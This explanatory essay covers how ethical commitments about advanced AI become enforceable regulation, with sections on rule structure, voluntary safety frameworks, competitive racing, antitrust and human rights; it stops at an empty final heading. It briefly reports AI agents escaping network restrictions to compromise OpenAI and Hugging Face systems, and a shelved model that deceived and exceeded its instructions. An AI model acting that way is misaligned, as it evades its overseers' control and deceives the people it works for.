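# How ethical commitments about advanced AI can be turned into enforceable regulation

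## What separates an ethical commitment from an enforceable rule?

An ethical commitment about artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated moral aim or principle, such as that AI should be safe, fair or under human control. It is still a commitment if no one can make the speaker honour it. An enforceable rule is a duty on a named party, backed by a body that can establish a breach and impose a consequence. Governments, companies and campaigners have produced hundreds of commitments since about 2016. There are far fewer enforceable rules for the most capable AI systems, and most are only a few years old.

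One ethical commitment is that humans must stay in control of AI. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind it as a core principle (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of the AI company OpenAI published much the same view in *People must remain in control of the future*. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

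Suppose a company leaves several hundred AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) running for a month with hardly anyone watching, and they do serious damage. No one could fine the company for breaking the commitment. Burnham was speaking to nations. Altman and Brockman were speaking for OpenAI, which can revise its beliefs whenever it likes. Trump and Xi, if Bessent has it right, were talking about armed forces. Even if a prosecutor got the case to court, the company would have a decent defense, since its staff wrote the agents' instructions and could have shut them down at any time, and someone read a summary every Friday. The commitment gives a judge no standard for deciding whether that counts as control.

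CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that unless an ethics code gives examples of what compliance looks like ("indicative actions"), each actor will define "appropriate human control" to suit its own values, and the weakest definition will prevail. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) cites the US State Department's view that vague diplomatic undertakings with no criteria for performance often reflect an intent not to be legally bound.

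### The seven parts

An enforceable rule needs seven parts. The table sets them against the human-control commitment and then against an invented rule about switching models off.

| Part | The question it answers | "Humans must stay in control of AI" | An invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Who has to obey? | Humans in general | A company that trains a general-purpose model |
| Trigger | When does the duty apply? | Always, for any AI, spam filters included | Once training passes a set amount of computation |
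| Conduct | What must the addressee do or avoid? | "Stay in control" | Be able to stop every copy it runs within an hour |
| Proof | What would show a breach? | No agreed test | A shutdown drill twice a year, in front of inspectors |
| Authority | Who decides? | Nobody | A national regulator with power to inspect |
| Sanction | What follows? | Bad press, perhaps | A fine, and no further use of the model until it passes |
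| Appeal | How can the addressee contest the finding? | Nothing to contest | Review by a court |

The invented rule is enforceable, but it covers much less than the commitment does. A company could pass every drill while its managers handed one decision after another to a model they would never switch off, and the drill does not cover copies that other people have downloaded. Anyone who drafts such a rule has to decide how much of the original aim to give up.

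In political science, *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) set out a syntax for the statements that govern behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026), which applies this syntax to AI agents, lists five components: who is governed; whether they must, must not or may act; what the action is; under what conditions; and the "or else", which is the consequence of a violation. A statement without an "or else" is a norm, and adding one makes it a rule.

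That distinction is less clear than it looks. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a critique of the scheme, argues that one can always assume some "or else" except in mere routine. This seems right, since OpenAI would presumably lose some goodwill, and perhaps some staff, if it dropped its talk of human control. A legal sanction differs because lawmakers set the range of consequences beforehand, and someone has the job of imposing them even when the press is not paying attention.

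The grammar describes sentences, so it leaves out proof, authority and appeal, which are institutions that somebody has to build and pay for. Abbott and colleagues call part of this "delegation", which means granting third parties the authority to interpret rules, apply them and settle disputes. A right of appeal is a concession to the accused, but it also makes the regulator more careful, because an official who may have to defend a finding before a judge needs a clear definition and decent evidence from the start.

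Drafters of principles usually take too little care in specifying who must follow them. The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, distinguishes between providers and deployers. A "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It can be a company, a public agency or a single person, and it is still a provider if it gives the product away free. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for anything beyond personal, non-professional activity. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes both definitions in full.

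The AI system itself is on neither list because, as *No One to Blame* (2026) points out, an actor without legal personhood cannot be a defendant, pay a fine or go to prison. So "AI must not deceive people" binds nobody until a drafter rewrites it as a duty on whoever builds or runs the system. Even then, the duty may be hard to enforce. One engineer the researchers interviewed said that with probabilistic systems it is "difficult to point the finger at someone".

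### Hard law and soft law

Lawyers use the term *hard law* for statutes, regulations and treaties that bind the parties they address. *Soft law* covers guidelines, pledges and standards that guide conduct but carry no legal sanction of their own. According to CSET, ethics guides and policy encourages, while law can compel.

Abbott and colleagues place commitments and rules on a sliding scale. They score an international agreement on three things: obligation (whether it is legally binding), precision (whether it defines the conduct unambiguously) and delegation (whether a third party applies it). Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently. Some non-binding texts, for instance, have very precise wording. The understanding that Bessent described would score low on all three. The two presidents also differed on what should come next. At the same Shenzhen talks, Xi called for AI to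 remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

Parties can agree on soft law faster than on binding law, and they can revise it more easily when they turn out to have misjudged the technology. OpenAI's proposal is soft law, at least for now. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman want the leading developers to agree on shared limits for the intelligence of their systems, and to raise a limit only once the matching safeguards exist.

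Legislation can also lack enforceable rules. In September 2021, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved a bill that set out foundations and principles for AI. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the bill as another soft form of regulation and says that hard regulation will have to wait until legislators consider a bill with "prohibitions and sanctions". A statute that restates a principle without specifying the conduct it covers or the consequences of a breach is still mostly a commitment.

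### What is different about advanced AI

A *model* is the trained core of an AI system, and its behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers fitted to data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote line by line. *General-purpose AI model* is the EU AI Act's term for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at any given time. *Superintelligence* means AI that surpasses humans across most or all cognitive tasks, though some legal definitions also include human-level AI.

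Politicians use the word "superintelligence" loosely. Altman and Brockman write of it as something to "look ahead" to, but in September 2026 the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If a law used the word that way, a ban on superintelligence would cover chatbots.

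Much of what governments have learned from regulating dangerous products applies to advanced AI, but not all of it. The first difficulty is that general-purpose models have so many uses. A regulator of lifts or heart valves knows what the product is for and can write tests for that use. A general-purpose model drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions, and its makers learn about many of its uses only after release.

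Developers also cannot fully predict what an AI system will do. When the EU AI Act was still a proposal, Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, explained why. Models capture patterns in past data, so developers can rarely guarantee that a system used in an open environment will not meet something it handles badly. It is unclear whether any finite amount of testing could find every way it might fail. That makes it hard to measure whether a system is acceptably reliable, and a regulator needs that measurement to prove a breach. Chatham House expected rigorous rules to need repeated review, beyond the existing processes for new weapons. In a November 2026 letter to Burnham, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, said current safety methods had "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times'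 *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Another difficulty is that much of product law works after the event. Someone gets hurt, a court awards damages, and the manufacturer changes the design. That sequence is useless if the first serious failure causes harm that nobody can undo. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the committee hearing, shows the kind of risk legislators have in mind. Liam Byrne, the MP who put the question, was worried about companies that use AI to improve AI without humans in the loop. Burnham replied by quoting the Institute's letter, which confirms that companies now use AI to build their next models and calls it "highly uncertain" how far this goes. If the fear is sound, the rule has to apply before the harm, when there is the least evidence.

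### From Asimov's laws to ethics guidelines

The best-known rules for intelligent machines come from a 1942 short story in which Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws. A robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman notes in *From Ethics to Law* (2023) that these were never law in the sense of a command that a state enforces. Asimov's fictional engineers built them into the robots' brains, where they constrained what a robot could do. Critics have also complained that the laws put the duty on the machine rather than its makers. South Korea still reportedly considered them as the basis for a Robot Ethics Charter in 2007.

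Organizations began publishing AI ethics principles in large numbers around 2016. Microsoft, IBM and Google published theirs in the first half of 2018. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the European Union followed in 2019, and the Pope endorsed a set in 2020. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* cites a count of 200 such documents, 129 of which date from 2017 to 2019.

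In the standard survey of the period, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 AI ethics documents, 88% of them issued after 2016, and sorted their contents under eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The United States and Britain produced 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country issued one of its own. This is one reason to be cautious about treating the counts as evidence of a global consensus, as people often do.

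Jobin and colleagues also found substantive disagreement over what the principles mean, why they matter, whom and what they apply to, and how to put them into practice. "Transparency" could mean publishing source code, disclosing how a company uses data, or just acknowledging that AI is in use. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but the demand for them conflicts with the demand to give people more control over their own data. Thirteen documents specified no audience, and 24 addressed only the issuer's own circle, such as its staff or members. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that named a responsible party differed on whether it was developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry". It also remained unclear who should enforce the principles.

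The eleven principles do not list human control separately. Chesterman, surveying much the same literature four years later, puts it first among six themes that he finds in virtually every document since 2018. The two surveys may differ mostly in how they group ideas, but the difference suggests some caution about how much a count of principles can establish.

### Why, when and how to regulate

Chesterman then asks whether these principles are necessary, a question the guidelines mostly do not address. The principles of accountability, privacy and non-discrimination largely require AI companies to obey laws most countries already have, and the safety principle is close to existing product liability. He thinks only transparency and human control might restrict AI beyond current law. Events in 2023 support his view. When an open letter called for a six-month pause on the most powerful language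 models, no government acted on it. Italy did ban ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, over its use of personal data, which a privacy law and a regulator already covered.

Chesterman's reasons for regulating start with market failure. Buyers know less about a product than its makers do, and bystanders bear harms they never agreed to. Other reasons are unrelated to efficiency. He concedes that autonomous weapons may one day comply with the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do, but he would still forbid them to decide whom to kill, because morality requires a human to take responsibility for the choice. He weighs these reasons against the harm to innovation. For example, after the United States limited stem cell research in 2001, its scientists in the field fell behind their foreign counterparts.

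Deciding when to regulate is harder. David Collingridge observed in 1980 that while a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it down, and that by the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. In 1906, for example, a British Royal Commission on the dangers of the motor car worried mainly about dust. One response is the precautionary principle, which favours acting against serious harm before the science is certain. Another is "masterly inactivity", or watchful waiting, which Chesterman thinks can allow time to form a strategy but is not itself a strategy.

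In 2023 he thought general AI was so far off that stopping well short of it would be excessive, a judgment that has held up poorly. He also wrote that measures such as a kill switch should become mandatory if the path to general AI became clearer. That condition now seems to be met, because companies are using AI to build its successors.

Chesterman sorts the problems into three groups. Where costs and benefits can be weighed, as with self-driving cars, ordinary liability and compulsory insurance will mostly be enough. Some uses, most obviously lethal force, call for a flat prohibition. And officials should not outsource certain public decisions, because the legitimacy of those decisions depends on someone the public can hold to account. Even the flat prohibition has an unclear boundary. If a machine finds the target, selects it and proposes the attack, the human who clicks "approve" may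 be a formality, since people tend to accept whatever a computer suggests. Chesterman would make sure that this person knows they will be held accountable for the decision. He thus treats control as largely a question of who answers for the outcome, which is narrower than what Burnham or Altman seem to mean by it, but a court could apply it.

Legislatures have since begun to act. The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, California has passed a frontier-model law, SB 53, and members of the US and UK legislatures introduced bills in 2026 to ban superintelligence. Article 14 of the EU Act, as *LAAF* (2026) summarises it, requires effective human oversight of AI that the law classes as high-risk.

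## Why not rely on companies' voluntary commitments?

Legislation takes years, and the companies that build frontier models have already promised much of what legislators want from them. Twelve developers have published a *safety framework*, a document stating which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Regulation would add little if companies reliably kept such promises.

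### The comparison with medicine

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) explained why promises might not be enough. Reviewers had noticed that many AI ethics documents relied on principles much like the four classic ones of medical ethics, which looked encouraging because medical ethics does influence how doctors behave. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, owe duties to their patients, and answer to courts and licensing boards. They also have a long professional history and tested methods for turning principles into practice. AI development had little of this in 2019, though some of it has changed since.

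A doctor has a *fiduciary* duty to put the patient's interests first, because the patient cannot judge the treatment and is easy to exploit. Without that duty, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), patients could undergo needless surgery and never know the treatment was a poor fit. AI companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders, and recent evidence supports Mittelstadt's argument on this point. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. It is hard to see how a company with bills that large could afford a long pause.

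Medicine acquired many of its norms through scandal. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt thought AI had not had a comparable scandal. It may have had one in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents under test at OpenAI got past their network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In September, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast. But the medical precedent is not very reassuring, because the Tuskegee study continued until 1972, 25 years after the Nuremberg Code, and Congress passed a research law two years later.

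The complaint about methods is now the most out of date. In 2019 developers had almost no proven way to turn a principle such as "prevention of harm" into a decision about a product. Safety frameworks now link principles to decisions. Anthropic's, for example, commits the company to particular safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. These include filters on what the model will answer and controls on who can bypass the filters. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, rates the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain and notes that they typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power.

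Accountability is still weak. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from their professional association can keep working. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes laboratories that define safety, assess whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results, without having to justify themselves to anyone. Some outside checks now exist. A third party reviews Anthropic's compliance with its main procedural commitments each year, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators permanent access on the same footing as employees. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. The main change since 2019 has come from legislators, who have begun to attach legal duties to the companies' own frameworks.

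Critics call it *ethics washing* when a company adopts principles mainly to look good and hold off regulation. Mittelstadt found the charge "difficult to dismiss", since a developer that signs a vague code loses nothing, improves its reputation and gives policymakers a reason not to legislate. However, motives are hard to prove and may matter less than the critics suppose. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which the mere existence of a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them, which presumably applies to sincere codes too.

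### Do pledges change conduct?

An early test on software developers had the same result. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting as lead developer at a new company. They told a random half that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version of it. They told the other half only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 dilemmas, one of which resembled Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests.

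The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. Students who said afterwards that they had recognised the Volkswagen scandal did answer differently, and none of them would build the cheating software. People may learn more from a memorable disaster than from a code, although this was a side result from 19 students. The choices were hypothetical, the control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect. Studies in other fields have had mixed results. The experiment also tested individuals who read a code that carried no penalty, so it is only indirect evidence about a company that has made a public promise.

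The most systematic evidence on companies concerns the pledges that 16 of them made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met each one by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

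The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing *model weights*, the trained numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and use to run it. The average score for this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Every company published what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government.

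These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its model weights well but disclosed nothing about it would get no points. Other scores are probably too generous. Several companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The pledge said only that companies would work on "protecting children", so the researchers had to decide what would count. The scores also cannot show whether a company did anything it would not have done anyway. Wang and colleagues do establish that nobody had set up a way to check whether companies had kept their pledges, so the public still could not tell two years after the first ones were made.

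The newer safety frameworks are more detailed, but no one seems to have published a full audit of whether developers follow them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments remained limited, partly because no standard external audit exists. The nearest thing is a study of how the commitments change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every version the author could find of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent or non-binding place. Where developers published explanations of their revisions, readers could not clearly identify 64% of the material changes from them, including 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The overall figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general area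 of a change is enough.

For example, Google DeepMind's framework once illustrated one of its danger thresholds with a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. A later version dropped the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. Claude models did much of the classifying under Zhu's direction, and no second person checked it independently. Still, voluntary commitments are a poor substitute for rules, because companies can weaken them without clearly telling anyone.

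### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. On 24 February 2026 the company released version 3.0 without that promise.

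*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the versions in detail. Anthropic used to require that future models be protected against theft by the most capable governments, but it now makes this a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It kept all its existing safeguards and added a public list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

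The old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to cases where a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, though he grants that readers could easily get the impression that it was more binding.

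Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it better to be honest about that than to keep a promise the company would not follow. They worry that other developers will copy the weakening without the extra reporting. Their argument is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour but a weak defence of voluntary commitments, because they assume that the most important one would have failed when tested. Anthropic's candour was also incomplete. It had published a marked-up comparison for most of its revisions but not for this one, its largest, and Zhu counts 58 material changes out of 86 that the company's explanation did not clearly identify.

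### When a company does hold back

Companies do sometimes restrain themselves at real cost. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model had failed the company's internal tests of *alignment*, the extent to which a model does what its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had been expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

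OpenAI gave up revenue, apparently with no order from any regulator, so it would be wrong to call the decision ethics washing. A rule written a year earlier might not have covered the behaviour that worried its staff. But OpenAI also chose the tests and the pass mark, and it could have lowered the mark. It confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Paying customers would also have noticed the fault, and few businesses want an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. Self-restraint is probably more reliable when the harm would fall on a company's own customers than when it would fall on strangers.

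Soft law is also quick. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in 29 months, faster than any legislature could. Companies can try out different methods before a government settles on one, and legislators can use what the companies learn. According to Williams and Freund, the early frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervision also began as an agreement among banks, and legislators later made it binding. On this view, voluntary commitments are a good way to find out what a rule should contain.

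### Why caution is hard to keep up alone

Anthropic said it dropped the pause because of competition. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

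Economists would call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms, A and B, can each either be cautious or race. The numbers below are invented payoffs for firm A, and higher is better. Firm B faces the same choices and payoffs.

| What the firms do | A's payoff with no rule | A's payoff with a fine of 2 for racing |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B is cautious | 4 | 2 |
| A is cautious, B races | 0 | 0 |
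| Both race | 1 | −1 |

In the column with no rule, if B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been cautious. A promise to be cautious doesn't change these payoffs, except through any embarrassment a company suffers for breaking it.

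A fine of 2 for racing makes caution the better choice. If B is cautious, A now gets 3 from caution and 2 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from caution and −1 from racing. Each firm can be cautious because it knows that the other has the same reason to be. To deter racing, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the gain from racing, which here is 1. If the firms expect a regulator to catch them only one time in three, the expected fine is about 0.67 and racing is again the better choice.

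The real situation may be less bleak than the table suggests. A firm that seriously fears a catastrophe might not want to race against a cautious rival. If the 4 in the table were a 2, each firm would be cautious for as long as it trusted the other to be. The firms would then need a way to check on each other rather than a fine. Some commitments in Anthropic's policy are conditional in this way, applying when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. However, the payoffs leave out harm to everyone except the firms, so two firms could be content with a race that the public would want to stop.

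### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Companies that don't want to slow down alone could agree to slow down together, but in the United States that may be illegal. Antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to restrict competition, and an agreement to improve products more slowly closely resembles one to sell less or charge more. Good intentions are not necessarily a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would endanger the public.

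On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the executives made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs would have to show that there was an agreement, and it is not obvious that four executives made one by publicly endorsing the same idea. But a company's lawyers might advise against meeting with competitors even if they expected to win such a case.

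Amodei anticipated this problem, and his essay asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which it could do without taking part in them. Altman said he would welcome a federal framework of safety requirements, but that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start work. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. His objection has some force, because a broad waiver could let a handful of firms decide in private how good a product the public may buy, and exclude new competitors in the name of safety. A waiver that covered only the exchange of test results and warnings would carry less of that risk, but it would also do less to slow the companies down.

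The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation. But each company says it cannot slow down alone. Regulation would avoid the antitrust problem, because a firm that obeys a statute has not conspired with anyone.

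## Whose ethics should the law enforce?

Unlike a company's ethics code, a statute binds people who disagree with it, so legislators need a better reason for choosing a principle than their own belief in it. People disagree about which ethical commitments on AI matter most, and about what the commitments they share mean.

People in Britain's debate over AI regulation have different ethical priorities and would write very different laws. In September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to a Commons committee that the government's overriding priority was "the safety and security of the British people". In December, ten campaigners and academics complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that the government was overlooking human rights. They cited systems that had led to Black people being refused housing and welfare.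 In earlier evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness had made a similar complaint about a planned AI bill, which the government said would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, argued that the risk of human extinction justified preventing superintelligence outright.

### Three kinds of commitment

Some commitments aim to prevent a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. Others protect individuals from discrimination, surveillance and decisions they cannot challenge. Others aim to share power and benefits, so that a few companies or governments do not end up with most of both. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned of an "existential risk to humanity" and called for agreed limits on advanced AI (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential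 risk to humanity’*). He also said that "a handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI" (quoted in Gizmodo, *UN Human Rights Chief Says a ‘Handful of Men’*).

Preventing misuse and protecting privacy sometimes conflict. A company that wants to catch someone using its model to design a pathogen has to scan private conversations, keep some of them and perhaps pass a few to the police. The same scanning covers millions of people who are asking about their health or their marriage. A law could limit the search to a few dangerous subjects and make companies delete everything else, but some privacy would still be lost.

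Sharing power can also make a catastrophe harder to prevent. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, which reduces the largest companies' control, but nobody can recall the weights. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes such models as difficult to control once released. A law that kept the most capable models inside a few well-guarded companies would avoid this problem, but it would give Türk's handful of men even more power.

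### Shared words, different rules

People can agree on a word like "fairness" but mean different things by it. The philosopher Iason Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people who all want AI to be fair may disagree about whether fairness concerns only processes, such as their freedom from harmful bias, or also who gains and loses from the technology.

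Even the narrower meaning can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend (the numbers in this example are invented).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Those who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Those the software flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 10 | 4 |

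In both groups, 80% of the people flagged will reoffend, and the software flags 80% of those who will reoffend. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that software that makes mistakes cannot equalise all three of these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. If a law requires only that software be "fair", a judge must decide which kind of unfairness to allow.

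"Control" has the same problem. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), said that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. The committee was referring to automated decisions about individuals, whereas Altman and Brockman of OpenAI use human control to mean that humanity should stay in charge of its future. A company could give every rejected loan applicant a proper human review and still build an AI system it couldn't switch off.

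### Starting from human rights

Human rights law has the advantage that most governments have already accepted it. The same committee spent more than a year comparing British law with human rights law, taking over 70 written submissions and holding ten hearings, before publishing *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. It concentrated on the rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy, and concluded that British law did not protect them adequately.

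The Joint Committee on Human Rights mostly gave examples of harms that had already happened. Organisations had used AI to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, to flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and to scan faces in public without consent. People often do not know that AI played a part in a decision, which makes the decision hard to challenge. The committee also found that developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot a fault or prevent the harm.

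The committee made 20 formal recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). It wants an AI bill, a single regulator, and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It would ban uses such as subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. It would also prohibit the development of "very powerful AI systems", such as superintelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and redress, yet it reached a position close to that of people whose main concern is human extinction. However, it did not mention the ban on very powerful systems in its announcement, and it left the exact list of prohibitions to a public consultation. The government's reply was due by 14 November, but Open Rights Group was still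 waiting for it on 1 December.

The main objection is that human rights law mostly concerns what states owe individuals, so it is unclear how it translates into rules for AI. Gabriel adds that negative rights, such as freedom from violence, have wide support but only rule certain actions out, while positive rights, such as access to health care, would give developers more guidance but have much less support. The EU has already turned some rights into binding prohibitions, but The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* points out that these all concern how someone applies AI to people, and none limits a system's capabilities.

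One reply comes from the philosopher Henry Shue, who holds that human rights guarantee protection against "standard threats", which can change over time. If AI creates new threats, people may have a claim to new protections. This is a reasonable argument for extending the law, but somebody still has to decide how far to extend it.

### Looking for agreement

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that reasonable people would always disagree about religion and morality, but could still agree on principles for living together. They might accept the same principle for different reasons. One person may oppose torture because human life is sacred, and another because torture causes misery. Rawls called this an *overlapping consensus*.

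Rawls was writing about the state, and Gabriel applied the idea to AI. Gabriel argued that the task is to find a fair way to choose principles rather than to identify the true moral theory, because building one group's doctrine into a powerful technology could become a form of domination. He thought human rights were a promising source of consensus, so he would probably have some sympathy with the committee.

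Gabriel also considered Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of that last principle would require AI to benefit the world's poorest people first.

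Consensus on a principle tends to break down when someone drafts the rule. Gabriel himself worried that words like "fairness" might be "placeholders" for differing views. He thought talk of a consensus might be premature, partly because companies had written the largest share of the ethics codes and much of the world had taken little part. The veil of ignorance does not solve this problem, since a philosopher has to guess what the people behind it would choose.

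### Leaving it to legislatures

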